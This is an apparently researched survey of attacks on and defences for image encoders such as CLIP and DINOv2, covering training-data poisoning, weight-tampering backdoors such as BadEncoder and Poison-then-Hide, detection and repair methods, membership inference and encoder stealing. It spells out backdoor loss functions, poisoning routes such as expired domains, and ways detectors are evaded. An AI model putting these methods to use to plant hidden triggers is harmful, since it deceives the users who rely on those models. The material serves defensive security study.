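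| Experiment | Poisoned images | Share of 3 million pairs (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 0.01 | about 50 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 75 | 0.0025 | 95.3 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 300 | 0.01 | 98.1 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,500 | 0.05 | 99.9 |

The captions may explain the gap. Bansal and colleagues used sentences such as "a photo of a banana", which closely match the ones a zero-shot classifier uses, while Carlini and Terzis took the captions for their backdoors from the dataset. Bansal and colleagues also trained for 64 epochs instead of 30, which gave the model more chances to learn the trigger.

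All these rates are for zero-shot classification. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor could work in this setting but fail when they trained a linear head on the same encoder's embeddings. A company that trains its own head might therefore be safer than the table suggests.

Attackers can also leave the captions unchanged and add the patch only to images whose captions already mention the target. A person checking the data would see a correctly captioned banana with an odd little square on it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues poisoned 0.07% of the data this way in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025). The backdoor worked 95% of the time on a ResNet-50 but only 19% of the time on a ViT-B/16.

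### Getting poisoned images into the data

Web datasets are often lists of links and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Many links stop working over time, so Huang and colleagues could obtain only 2.3 million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions.

Anyone who buys an expired domain can put a new image at the old address. According to Huang and colleagues, Carlini and others showed in 2024 that this is a cheap way to poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset. The attacker controls the image but not its caption in the dataset, so they would look for links whose captions already mention the target.

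In a dataset of 400 million pairs, the size of CLIP's, 0.01% is 40,000 images and 0.0001% is 400. It's unclear whether an attacker would need that many, because success may depend on the number of poisoned images rather than their share of the data.

### Tampering with the weights

An attacker who already has the encoder doesn't need to poison its original training data. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, fine-tuned a clean encoder f into a backdoored copy f′. They needed a set of unlabelled images x, a trigger e, and at least one reference image r of the class they wanted the model to output, such as a photograph of a truck. Their method minimises the average over x of

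−cos(f′(x + e), f′(r)) − λ₁ cos(f′(r), f(r)) − λ₂ cos(f′(x), f(x)),

where x + e is the image with the trigger pasted on, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, both normally set to 1.

The first term moves the embedding of every image with the trigger towards that of the truck. The second keeps the truck's embedding near where it started, so that a classifier still recognises it as a truck. The third keeps the embeddings of clean images where they were, which hides the attack. On a small encoder, the full method succeeded 99.7% of the time. Without the second term, success fell to 59%. Without the third, it fell to 9%, and clean accuracy dropped from 76% to 50%.

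The victim trains a classifier on embeddings from the backdoored encoder, and the classifier learns to label that region of the embedding space "truck". The attacker doesn't touch the classifier or its training data. The table gives attack success rates with a white square in the corner of the image as the trigger.

| Encoder | Classifier | Traffic signs (%) | Everyday objects (%) | House numbers (%) |
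|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10 | Trained head | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | Trained head | 98.9 | 99.99 | 99.9 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | Trained head | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.99 |
| OpenAI's CLIP | Zero-shot | 99.8 | 99.96 | 100 |

The backdoor lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean images by at most 1.8 percentage points. The house-number result for zero-shot CLIP is a weak test, because even without a backdoor the model was only 11.7% accurate on those images, and the white square produced the target answer 53.6% of the time.

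Jia and colleagues had no access to CLIP's training data, so they used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10. A single encoder could also carry backdoors for several tasks, each with its own trigger. The attack's main weakness is that the victim's classifier has to recognise the reference image correctly. In one test, the success rate was 99.7% with one truck photograph and 0.2% with another. An attacker can avoid this problem by using several reference images, and three truck photographs together gave a success rate of 99.2%.

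An attacker can also tamper with a released model by fine-tuning it on poisoned data. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The backdoor worked 94.6% of the time, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%.

Researchers have also planted backdoors in vision transformers trained as classifiers. BadViT and TrojViT, both covered by *Safety at Scale*, use patch triggers that attract the model's attention. BadSAM planted a backdoor in a customised version of SAM, so the threat extends beyond classifiers.

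### A backdoor that fine-tuning switches on

Fully fine-tuning an encoder often removes an ordinary backdoor. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned CLIP encoders on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, which cut the success rates of four kinds of backdoor to between 0% and 0.2%.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, developed an attack that exploits this step. It has three stages:

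1. **Find a trigger.** The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on data resembling the victim's. They then search for a faint pattern, spread over the whole image, that makes the fine-tuned copies give the target answer but has no such effect on the original.
2. **Plant it.** They train the encoder on the victim's kind of task and on the trigger at the same time. Extra loss terms keep the weights and outputs close to the original model's.
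3. **Hide it.** They train the model to ignore the trigger. Whenever the trigger is present, some other class has to outscore the target class by at least 2.

The attacker releases the encoder with the hidden trigger as an ordinary pre-trained model. In a test with a ResNet-50 and aerial photographs, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time before the victim fine-tuned the model on clean data and 87% of the time afterwards.

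Jin and colleagues think this works because the second stage stores the backdoor in the same features as the task itself, so fine-tuning cannot easily overwrite one without the other. In their experiments, encoders that had learned the task better during poisoning tended to have stronger backdoors after fine-tuning. The trigger also matters. Random noise and simple wave patterns worked during poisoning, but fine-tuning largely erased their effect.

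The attacker needs to know what kind of task the victim has in mind, choose the class they want as the output, and have some images for that task, but they don't need the victim's own images or training settings. To attack a pneumonia detector, for example, they could use public chest X-rays.

This requirement is strict. When the attacker prepared for a dataset of house-number photographs, the backdoor flipped 45% of eligible images in that dataset. When the victim instead fine-tuned on handwritten digits, which have the same ten classes, it flipped only 0.04%.

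Smaller differences between datasets did less harm to the attack. The table shows results when the attacker prepared with one collection of aerial photographs and the victim fine-tuned on another, with "parking lot" as the target class. The stricter measure leaves out pictures of parking lots and doesn't count a success if the model already answered "parking lot" without the trigger.

| Encoder | Images classified as the target (%) | Stricter measure (%) |
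|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.0 | 48.9 |
| DINOv2 | 55.8 | 39.7 |

The CLIP results varied a lot between runs, with a margin of error of about 17 points on the stricter measure. This version of CLIP had also already been fine-tuned on ImageNet classes, so it differed slightly from the encoder OpenAI released. Even so, the best earlier attack of this type scored under 1% on CLIP and about 5% on DINOv2 by the same measure.

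A single run suggests that LoRA can activate the backdoor too. On a small ResNet-18, the attack succeeded 55% of the time after the victim updated only 2.5% of the parameters.

### Cleaning the dataset

A developer who trains on web data can look for poisoned pairs and remove them. Huang and colleagues found that poisoned images can be detected because they are rare.

Their method trains a CLIP model on the untrusted data, embeds the training images and compares them in random batches of 1,024. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch that contains one poisoned image has only about a 10% chance of containing another. The trigger also moves the poisoned image's embedding away from those of pictures with similar content, so the image usually has no close neighbours in the batch.

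One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, measures this by comparing distances:

score(q) = (1/k) Σ d(q)/d(o),

where d(·) is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour, and the sum runs over the k images o nearest to q. If d is 0.9 for a suspect image and 0.6 for each of its neighbours, its score is 1.5. An ordinary image scores about 1.

In the table, "detection" is the AUROC, so 50% is no better than guessing. The poisoning rates ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%.

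| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success (%) | ResNet-50: detection (%) | ViT-B/16: attack success (%) | ViT-B/16: detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 96.4 |
| Patch with unchanged captions | 95.0 | 97.1 | 19.0 | 71.5 |
| Faint image blended over the picture | 75.9 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7 | 98.7 | 36.2 | 86.2 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100 | 99.96 | 100 | 98.5 |

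Detection was worse with the vision transformer, partly because some of the attacks barely worked on it. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 even if the final model will be a transformer, which is sensible because the two models don't have to match.

Removing the most suspicious 10% of pairs and retraining cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%, with little effect on clean accuracy. For the simple patch, removing 1% was enough. Many of the removed pairs were of little use anyway, such as placeholder images for pictures that were no longer available.

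Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, but the developer also has to train one model before cleaning and another afterwards. Each training run took about 100 GPU-hours at this scale. None of the attacks in the main comparison tried to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about it could look for triggers that give poisoned images more ordinary neighbours.

### Reconstructing the trigger

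People who download an encoder usually can't clean its training data, but they can search the encoder for a trigger. Older tools such as Neural Cleanse search classifiers for a small pattern that turns every image into one class. These tools work poorly for backdoored encoders. Neural Cleanse missed all three of Jia and colleagues' backdoored classifiers, and it can't run on an encoder alone because an encoder has no classes.

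*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduces DECREE, a detection method that needs no classes or labels. It relies on a backdoored encoder giving unrelated images nearly the same embedding when they contain the trigger. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between random images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29.

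DECREE searches for the smallest patch that pushes the average similarity above 0.99, and flags the encoder if that patch is less than a tenth of the largest possible size. A clean encoder should need a much larger patch, because no small trigger can push every image into the same region.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The encoders included models trained on ImageNet and versions of CLIP, and the defender didn't need the original training data. But all the encoders were ResNets, and all the backdoors used a fixed trigger.

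Feng and colleagues also tried an attack that reduces the similarity between images with the trigger. The resulting score was 0.14, so DECREE missed the backdoor, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They count this as evidence that DECREE is robust. That seems generous, since many attackers would be satisfied with an undetected backdoor that works about 70% of the time.

DECREE can also miss triggers spread over the whole image. Jin and colleagues tested it on ten *Poison-then-Hide* models, five before fine-tuning and five after, and it flagged none of them. The trigger in those models faintly alters every pixel, so there may be no small patch to find.

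CLIP-Inspector, from 2026, did much better. It reconstructs triggers using images unlike those in the model's task, then uses them to repair the model. When Jin and colleagues adapted it to their attack, it flagged all five of their backdoored CLIP models and cut the attack's success rate to 2.15%, while clean accuracy stayed at 95%. This is encouraging, but with only five models tested, the true detection rate could be as low as about 55%. The method also works only on CLIP, so someone who has downloaded DINOv2 can't use it.

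### Repairing the encoder

A user can try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. CleanCLIP fine-tunes a suspect model on clean image-text pairs with two losses. The first is CLIP's usual loss, which matches images with texts. The second compares images only with images and texts only with texts, and trains the model to encode an altered copy of a picture close to the original. A backdoor depends on a false link between an image pattern and a text, and the second loss does not reward that link.

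Both losses are needed to weaken the attack while keeping most of the clean accuracy. When the model was fine-tuned with the matching loss alone, a patch-trigger attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time. The second loss alone cut the success rate to 0.9%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 19.1% to 13.1%. Using both losses cut the success rate to 10.5% and kept clean accuracy at 18.1%.

Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 clean pairs for this. With 10,000 pairs, the patch still worked 53% of the time, although the method removed an invisible warping trigger almost completely. On their poisoned version of OpenAI's CLIP, 250,000 clean pairs cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%, so an attacker who can keep trying would still succeed fairly often.

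Clean data may be hard to guarantee. Bansal and colleagues assumed that their copy of Conceptual Captions was clean before they poisoned it. Huang and colleagues later found what appears to be an accidental backdoor in the same dataset.

*Poison-then-Hide* causes a different problem, because a repair that looks successful can come undone when the user fine-tunes the model again. Jin and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50:

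- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that clean images don't activate. Applied before the victim's fine-tuning, it lowered the attack's eventual success from 87% to 60%. Applied afterwards, it cut success to 20%, but accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. More fine-tuning restored the accuracy and brought the attack back to 48%.
- MIMIC trains a replacement with help from a clean reference encoder. It cut success below 4%, but further fine-tuning raised it again, to between 7% and 47% depending on the model and the reference.
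- MARTINI reconstructs triggered images and retrains the model to label them correctly. The attack still worked 81.5% of the time after fine-tuning.

The seven defences tested did not include CleanCLIP. Because CleanCLIP is a form of fine-tuning, it might activate the backdoor instead of removing it, and this should be tested.

### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

A defender can also leave a suspect encoder unchanged and screen each image at run time. DeDe trains a decoder to rebuild images from their embeddings and rejects any image whose reconstruction is badly wrong. Against *Poison-then-Hide*, it rejected 79% to 89% of clean images and was hardly better than chance at telling clean and triggered images apart.

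*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest published results. It relies on the fact that good encoders trained separately tend to represent the same images as similar. If a trigger makes a backdoored encoder give a picture of a dog an embedding typical of trucks, two trusted encoders will probably still give it one typical of dogs, and the mismatch reveals the attack.

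Embeddings from different encoders can't be compared directly, so Chen and colleagues train a transformer to compare them. It takes one embedding from the suspect encoder and one from each trusted encoder, normally SigLIP 2 and DINOv2. During training, it learns to give a high score when all the embeddings come from the same clean image and a low score when the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different image. At run time, a low score suggests a trigger. The method needs no labels, examples of the attack or access to the suspect encoder's weights.

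A second version corrects the embedding. It adds noise to clean embeddings from the suspect encoder and learns to restore them, using the trusted encoders' embeddings as a guide. When an image contains a trigger, this version moves the suspect encoder's embedding towards one consistent with the trusted encoders' embeddings.

Chen and colleagues tested the correction against seven backdoor attacks on a DINO ViT-B/16, including BadEncoder. On average, it cut the attacks' success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Accuracy on clean images was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence. For two attacks on CLIP ViT-B/16, the success rate fell to 0%, with accuracy of 54.8% on triggered images and 64.0% on clean ones. The correction was less effective against ordinary adversarial examples, which still succeeded 36% of the time.

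The defence depends heavily on the trusted encoders. In a harder test, Chen and colleagues used four trusted encoders and let the attacker corrupt some of them. The attack's success rose from 0% to 25.7% when only SigLIP 2 was corrupted, and to 70.3% when DINOv2 was too. Few attackers could tamper with the official releases from Google and Meta, but both encoders are public, so an attacker could design a trigger that also works on them as an adversarial perturbation, much as X-Transfer fools many encoders at once.

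Chen and colleagues also prove that, for an ideal scoring function, the average gap between matched and mismatched embeddings is at least as large as the information the encoders share. The proof assumes that each mismatched embedding comes from another image picked at random. It doesn't guarantee protection against backdoors, because an attacker chooses the embedding.

They didn't test a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. The defence might well detect one, because it uses only the final embeddings, but the user would have to train it on the fine-tuned encoder.

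Anyone who can run two trusted encoders on every image could often build on DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 instead of the suspect encoder. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder has something the others lack, such as training on medical scans, but specialised encoders are also the most likely to disagree with general-purpose models on clean images.

### How realistic are the experiments?

The backdoor experiments on large, web-trained encoders all changed the model after its original training. The experiments that poisoned the original training data used much smaller datasets.

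| Experiment | Encoder | Original training data | How the backdoor got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | ResNet-50 CLIP | 3 million pairs | Poisoned training data |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 CLIP | 2.3 million pairs in the main tests | Poisoned training data |
| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-50 CLIP | 3 million pairs | Poisoned training data |
| Bansal and colleagues | OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP | 400 million pairs | Poisoned fine-tuning |
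| Jia and colleagues | OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million pairs | Altered weights |
| Jin and colleagues | DINOv2 | 142 million images | Altered weights |

There is good evidence that someone can tamper with a model like CLIP and republish it, but only indirect evidence that an outsider could backdoor a future model of this kind through its training data. The models trained on 3 million pairs reached about 19% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, while OpenAI's model with the same type of image encoder reached 59.6%. Backdooring a model that learns so much more from its data might take more poisoned examples or fewer. Testing this properly would require training a web-scale model on poisoned data, which few groups outside large companies can afford.

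The defences are also less proven on vision transformers, the design that most current encoders use. DECREE's main tests used only ResNets, and the dataset-cleaning method worked less well on a vision transformer.

Huang and colleagues found one probable backdoor in an encoder that people actually use. While looking for outliers in Conceptual Captions, they noticed 798 similar pictures captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the rate that Carlini and Terzis used for a deliberate backdoor. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger for this caption from a public model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP-type models. Adding the trigger to ImageNet pictures made the model choose the birthday-cake caption 98.9% of the time.

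Nobody seems to have planted this trigger on purpose. Its success rate alone doesn't prove it is a backdoor, because an optimised patch can also force a chosen answer from a clean model. The repeated pictures make a backdoor the more likely explanation. The trigger Huang and colleagues recovered from their own model, which was trained on the same kind of data, worked 92.4% of the time.

There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a deliberate backdoor in a widely used public encoder. Feng and colleagues had to make their own backdoored encoders for testing because so few were available. This is somewhat reassuring, but a well-made backdoor wouldn't show up in normal use. Users can easily avoid republished copies by downloading from the original developer and checking that the file matches the official release, although this can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the training data.

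## Can an encoder be copied, or made to reveal its training images?

Researchers have used a few thousand queries to copy small encoders well enough for simple tasks. They could also usually tell whether a particular image was in a small encoder's training data. The evidence that either attack works on large encoders trained on web data is much weaker.

### Testing whether an image was in the training data

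A membership inference attack tests whether a particular image was in a model's training data. If several hospitals train an encoder together, for example, one might use the attack to identify another's patient scans. A photographer could use the same attack to check whether a company had trained on their pictures without permission.

The first method for encoders of this kind came from Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*. It applies to contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to differently cropped or recoloured copies of one image. After many epochs (passes through the data), copies of a training image tend to agree more closely than copies of an unseen image. The test has four steps:

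1. Make ten altered copies of the image.
2. Query the encoder for the embedding of each copy.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 10 × 9/2 = 45 values.
4. Sort the values and pass them to a small classifier, which answers "member" or "non-member".

The classifier needs examples with known answers, so the attacker trains a "shadow" encoder on 10,000 of their own images and keeps another 10,000 out of the training set.

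Half the test images were in the encoder's training set, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. On Tiny-ImageNet, the attack was 88.7% accurate when the attacker didn't know the target's architecture, training method or kind of training data, and 96.5% accurate when they knew all three. On CIFAR10, accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 91.4%.

Even 91.4% accuracy is too low for many audits. At that level, the test caught 93.5% of members but also flagged about 10% of non-members. If only 1% of a photographer's pictures were in the training data, about 92% of the pictures it flagged would be false alarms.

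The conditions also favoured the attacker. The targets were ResNet-18 encoders trained for 1,600 epochs on only 10,000 images, and the attack became less accurate as the training set grew. CLIP was trained for only 32 epochs on a dataset 40,000 times as large.

*EncoderMI* reports 66% to 75% accuracy for its attack on CLIP, but this isn't good evidence that the attack worked. OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data, so the paper uses ordinary pictures from Google and Flickr as likely members. Its non-members are pairs of pictures joined into single images. Two crops of a joined image may show two unrelated scenes, so their embeddings would often disagree even if CLIP had memorised nothing.

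Training a shadow encoder is also impractical at this scale. *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models* (2023) reports that training CLIP takes 18 days even with hundreds of GPUs. The paper's simplest attack instead measures the similarity between an image and its caption, because CLIP's training increases this similarity for every pair it is trained on. However, an accurately captioned image can score highly without being in the training data, and the attack can't be used on DINO models because they have no text encoder.

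*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) tests whether a person, rather than a particular image, appeared in CLIP's training data. The attacker gives CLIP several photographs of someone and a list of possible names. If CLIP keeps choosing the right name, its training data probably linked that name to that face.

### Recovering an object from its background

Language models and image generators can reproduce training examples when prompted repeatedly, as Wang and Luan describe. An encoder returns only embeddings, so researchers need another way to find out what it has memorised.

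Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, cut a piece of background out of a training image and asked whether its embedding revealed the object in the rest of the picture. A correct answer doesn't prove memorisation, because a crop showing a basketball player suggests a basketball to any good encoder. They therefore used a control model:

1. Split ImageNet into three separate sets, A, B and X.
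2. Train one encoder on A and another, the control, on B, in the same way.
3. Take a crop from an image in A that contains none of the labelled object.
4. Embed the crop with the first encoder, find the most similar images in X, and use their most common label as the guess.
5. Repeat step 4 with the control encoder, which has never seen the image.

If both encoders give the right answer, ordinary correlation probably explains it. If only the encoder trained on the image does, it has probably memorised something about that image. In one example, the crop came from a picture of a dam but showed only water. The control encoder matched the crop with sea turtles and submarines, while the encoder trained on the picture matched it with dams.

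Most of the experiments used VICReg, a self-supervised method that, like DINO, learns from altered views of the same image. After 1,000 epochs, the first encoder's guess was right and the control's was wrong for more than 15% of the first encoder's training images. The reverse was true for under 5%, which roughly indicates how often such a difference arises by chance, so Meehan and colleagues conclude that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training set. On the 1% of images where the first encoder's matches agreed most, its guesses were nearly 95% accurate.

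Longer training made this much worse. On each encoder's most confident 20% of guesses, the accuracy gap between the two grew from under 10 percentage points at 250 epochs to over 30 at 1,000. A standard check for overfitting, which compares a linear classifier's accuracy on training and test images, didn't reveal the change. Increasing the training set from 100,000 to 500,000 images made almost no difference. The gap varied widely by training method, from 8 points for BYOL to about 33 for the worst method.

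Those figures come from the projector, a few extra layers that developers use during training and usually remove afterwards. Without it the gap was much smaller, so the figures probably overstate what a released encoder would reveal. Changing one setting in VICReg's loss also reduced memorisation considerably, with little effect on accuracy.

Meehan and colleagues also trained an image generator to turn embeddings into pictures. Given a patch of water from a training image, it produced a black swan like the one in that image. The method averaged the embeddings of similar public images, so the result resembled the original but wasn't a copy. The attacker also needed the exact pixels of part of the training image, which makes the method more useful for measuring memorisation than for stealing pictures.

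Stored embeddings may be a more practical risk. The same kind of generator can recover an object's colour and orientation from the embedding of a whole image, even if the encoder never trained on that image. A company should therefore protect a search index of embeddings much as it would protect the images themselves.

### What is known about CLIP and newer encoders

In *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024) adapted the test to CLIP-type models. They used a training caption to retrieve public images, then counted how many objects from the training image paired with that caption appeared in them. A model trained on that image retrieved more of these objects than a control model did, including objects that the caption didn't mention. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) reports that randomising the caption text during training reduced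 this memorisation most effectively, without a severe loss of performance.

*Captured by Captions* (2025) measures memorisation directly from CLIP's embeddings and finds that it can be reduced without any loss of performance. The two studies use different measures, which can disagree. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) found that MAE encoders scored much higher than other encoders on the déjà vu test, but not on the paper's own measure. The paper suggests that MAE's training, which hides most of each image, creates strong links between backgrounds and objects, and that the déjà vu test picks up these links.

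*Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (2025) provides the most relevant result for public encoders. Training a second copy of a large public model as a control is hard, so the method uses a much simpler model to estimate ordinary correlation. Public encoders typically memorised less than similar models trained on a subset of the same data. The 2023 percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to public encoders.

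Much recent work on membership inference has moved to complete vision-language models. Examples include *Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for LVLMs via Prior Knowledge-Calibrated Memory Probing* (2025) and *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models via Cross-modal Semantic Alignment* (2026). A leak from such a system could come from the language model's training or the encoder's, so these attacks can't show how much DINOv2 or SigLIP 2 reveals on its own.

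### Copying an encoder through its interface

Some companies sell access to an encoder without releasing its weights. Customers send images and receive embeddings, which an attacker can use to train a copy of the encoder.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, train a copy g of the target f by minimising the average over the attacker's images x of

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ + λ‖f(x) − g(a(x))‖,

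where a(x) is a randomly flipped or recoloured version of x, and λ is normally 20. The second term reuses f(x), the embedding of the unaltered image, because a good encoder should give both versions nearly the same embedding. The attacker therefore pays for only one query per image. In one test this took 2,500 queries instead of 252,500, and the copy was just as accurate.

They copied OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP and a commercial encoder from the company Clarifai, then trained classifiers on the originals and the copies.

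| Task | CLIP (%) | Copy of CLIP (%) | Clarifai (%) | Copy of Clarifai (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.7 | 96.6 | 97.4 | 97.0 |
| Clothing | 90.4 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 88.2 |
| House numbers | 70.9 | 71.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| Traffic signs | 80.5 | 74.5 | 61.0 | 58.2 |

Copying CLIP took 113,000 images and 53.9 hours on one GPU, while OpenAI used 255,744 GPU-hours on a different type of GPU to train the original. Copying Clarifai's encoder took 5,000 queries and cost $16.

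These tasks are too easy to show that the copies match CLIP or Clarifai in general. In a smaller experiment, an encoder trained on the attacker's own 2,500 images, without querying the target, scored 71.4% on traffic signs. The copy scored 79.2% and the target 80.7%, so copying added only about eight points. A harder test would compare the original and the copy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes or inside a vision-language model.

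*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) introduces Cont-Steal, which replaces the distance with a contrastive loss. The loss pulls the copy's embedding of an image towards the target's embedding of the same image and pushes it away from the embeddings of other images. When the attacker's images differed from the target's training data, the contrastive loss raised the copy's accuracy from 45.7% to 71.4%. The main experiments used ResNet-18 encoders, but Sha and colleagues also report good results on CLIP, MAE and a vision transformer.

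One of their copies cost $11.83, compared with $58.68 to train the original. The saving is modest because the original was small. Queries made up $10 of the copy's cost, and the price of a query doesn't depend on how much the provider spent on training.

### When the weights are already public

Copying matters for encoders that a company keeps private, including public models that it has fine-tuned on valuable data. An attacker can also use a copy to prepare adversarial images against the original. Anyone can download CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, so nobody needs to copy them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their CLIP experiment has no practical relevance for this reason.

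Fine-tuned models may be especially easy to copy. *DiMEx* (2026) cites evidence that models fine-tuned from vision transformers are significantly more vulnerable to copying than convolutional ones, because foundation models share a feature space that transfers well. An attacker who starts from the same public encoder would have much less to learn.

Sometimes an attacker only needs to identify the encoder. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) works out a hidden encoder's patch size and image preprocessing by querying the vision-language model that contains it. These details help the attacker choose a better surrogate.

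Publishing the weights makes membership inference easier, because the attacker can query the encoder without limit and the developer can no longer round the embeddings or add noise to them.

### What the defences cost honest users

A provider can alter each embedding before returning it, to make it less useful for training a copy. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR10. The figures are accuracies on traffic signs.

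| Defence | Honest customer (%) | Copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| Keep only the 50 largest of 512 values | 72.6 | 74.5 |
| Round to one decimal place | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| Add harmful changes of up to 0.05 | 70.8 | 56.5 |
| Add harmful changes of up to 0.1 | 56.9 | 40.3 |

The first two defences hurt customers more than the thief. Harmful changes, which the provider designs to spoil the copy's training, hurt the thief more than customers, but customers' accuracy still fell by about 10 points at the smaller setting and 24 at the larger. This test also assumed that the provider knew the thief's training settings. Random noise hurt customers even more. When Sha and colleagues added enough to cut a copy's accuracy from 72.9% to 41.0%, the customer's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 9.8%.

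*BESA* cites a fall in a copy's accuracy from 78.12% to 42.07% as evidence that such defences work. But in the original experiment, the same defence also cut honest customers' accuracy from 79.69% to 49.49%. *BESA* also shows how an attacker can undo the changes these defences make to embeddings. The attacker applies known defences to their own encoders, trains a classifier to recognise which defence the provider uses, and trains a generator to restore the clean embeddings. This improved the accuracy of copies by up to 24.63%.

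Limiting the number of queries would block legitimate customers before thieves, because training and testing the four classifiers on Clarifai's encoder took about 291,000 queries, while copying the encoder took 5,000. A more promising defence is for the provider to penalise users whose images cover an unusually large part of the embedding space, since a thief's images tend to cover far more of it than those of a customer with one task. This could still harm a customer with varied images, such as a general image search engine.

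Watermarks are meant to help an encoder's owner prove that it was copied, not to prevent copying. Sha and colleagues used a BadEncoder backdoor as a watermark, expecting a copy to inherit it. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time on the original but only 13.0% on the copy, close to the 9.5% they measured on a clean model. The watermark barely affected ordinary accuracy, but an owner who uses it is selling customers an encoder with a working backdoor. SSLGuard, a later watermark, was designed to survive copying.

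Dataset inference checks whether a suspect encoder responds differently to the owner's private training images than to similar images the owner didn't train on. A copy of the owner's encoder should show this difference, but an independently trained encoder shouldn't. The method requires no change to the owner's encoder or its outputs, so it doesn't affect honest users. Sha and colleagues report that the Cont-Steal attack easily bypasses dataset inference.

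Dataset inference also conflicts with protecting the training data, because it relies on traces that the training images leave in the encoder. The simplest defence against membership inference is to stop training earlier, which weakens those traces but lowers accuracy on tasks that use the encoder. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single image can affect the model much, would give a formal privacy guarantee. *EncoderMI* leaves it for future work and warns that the loss of accuracy could be large.
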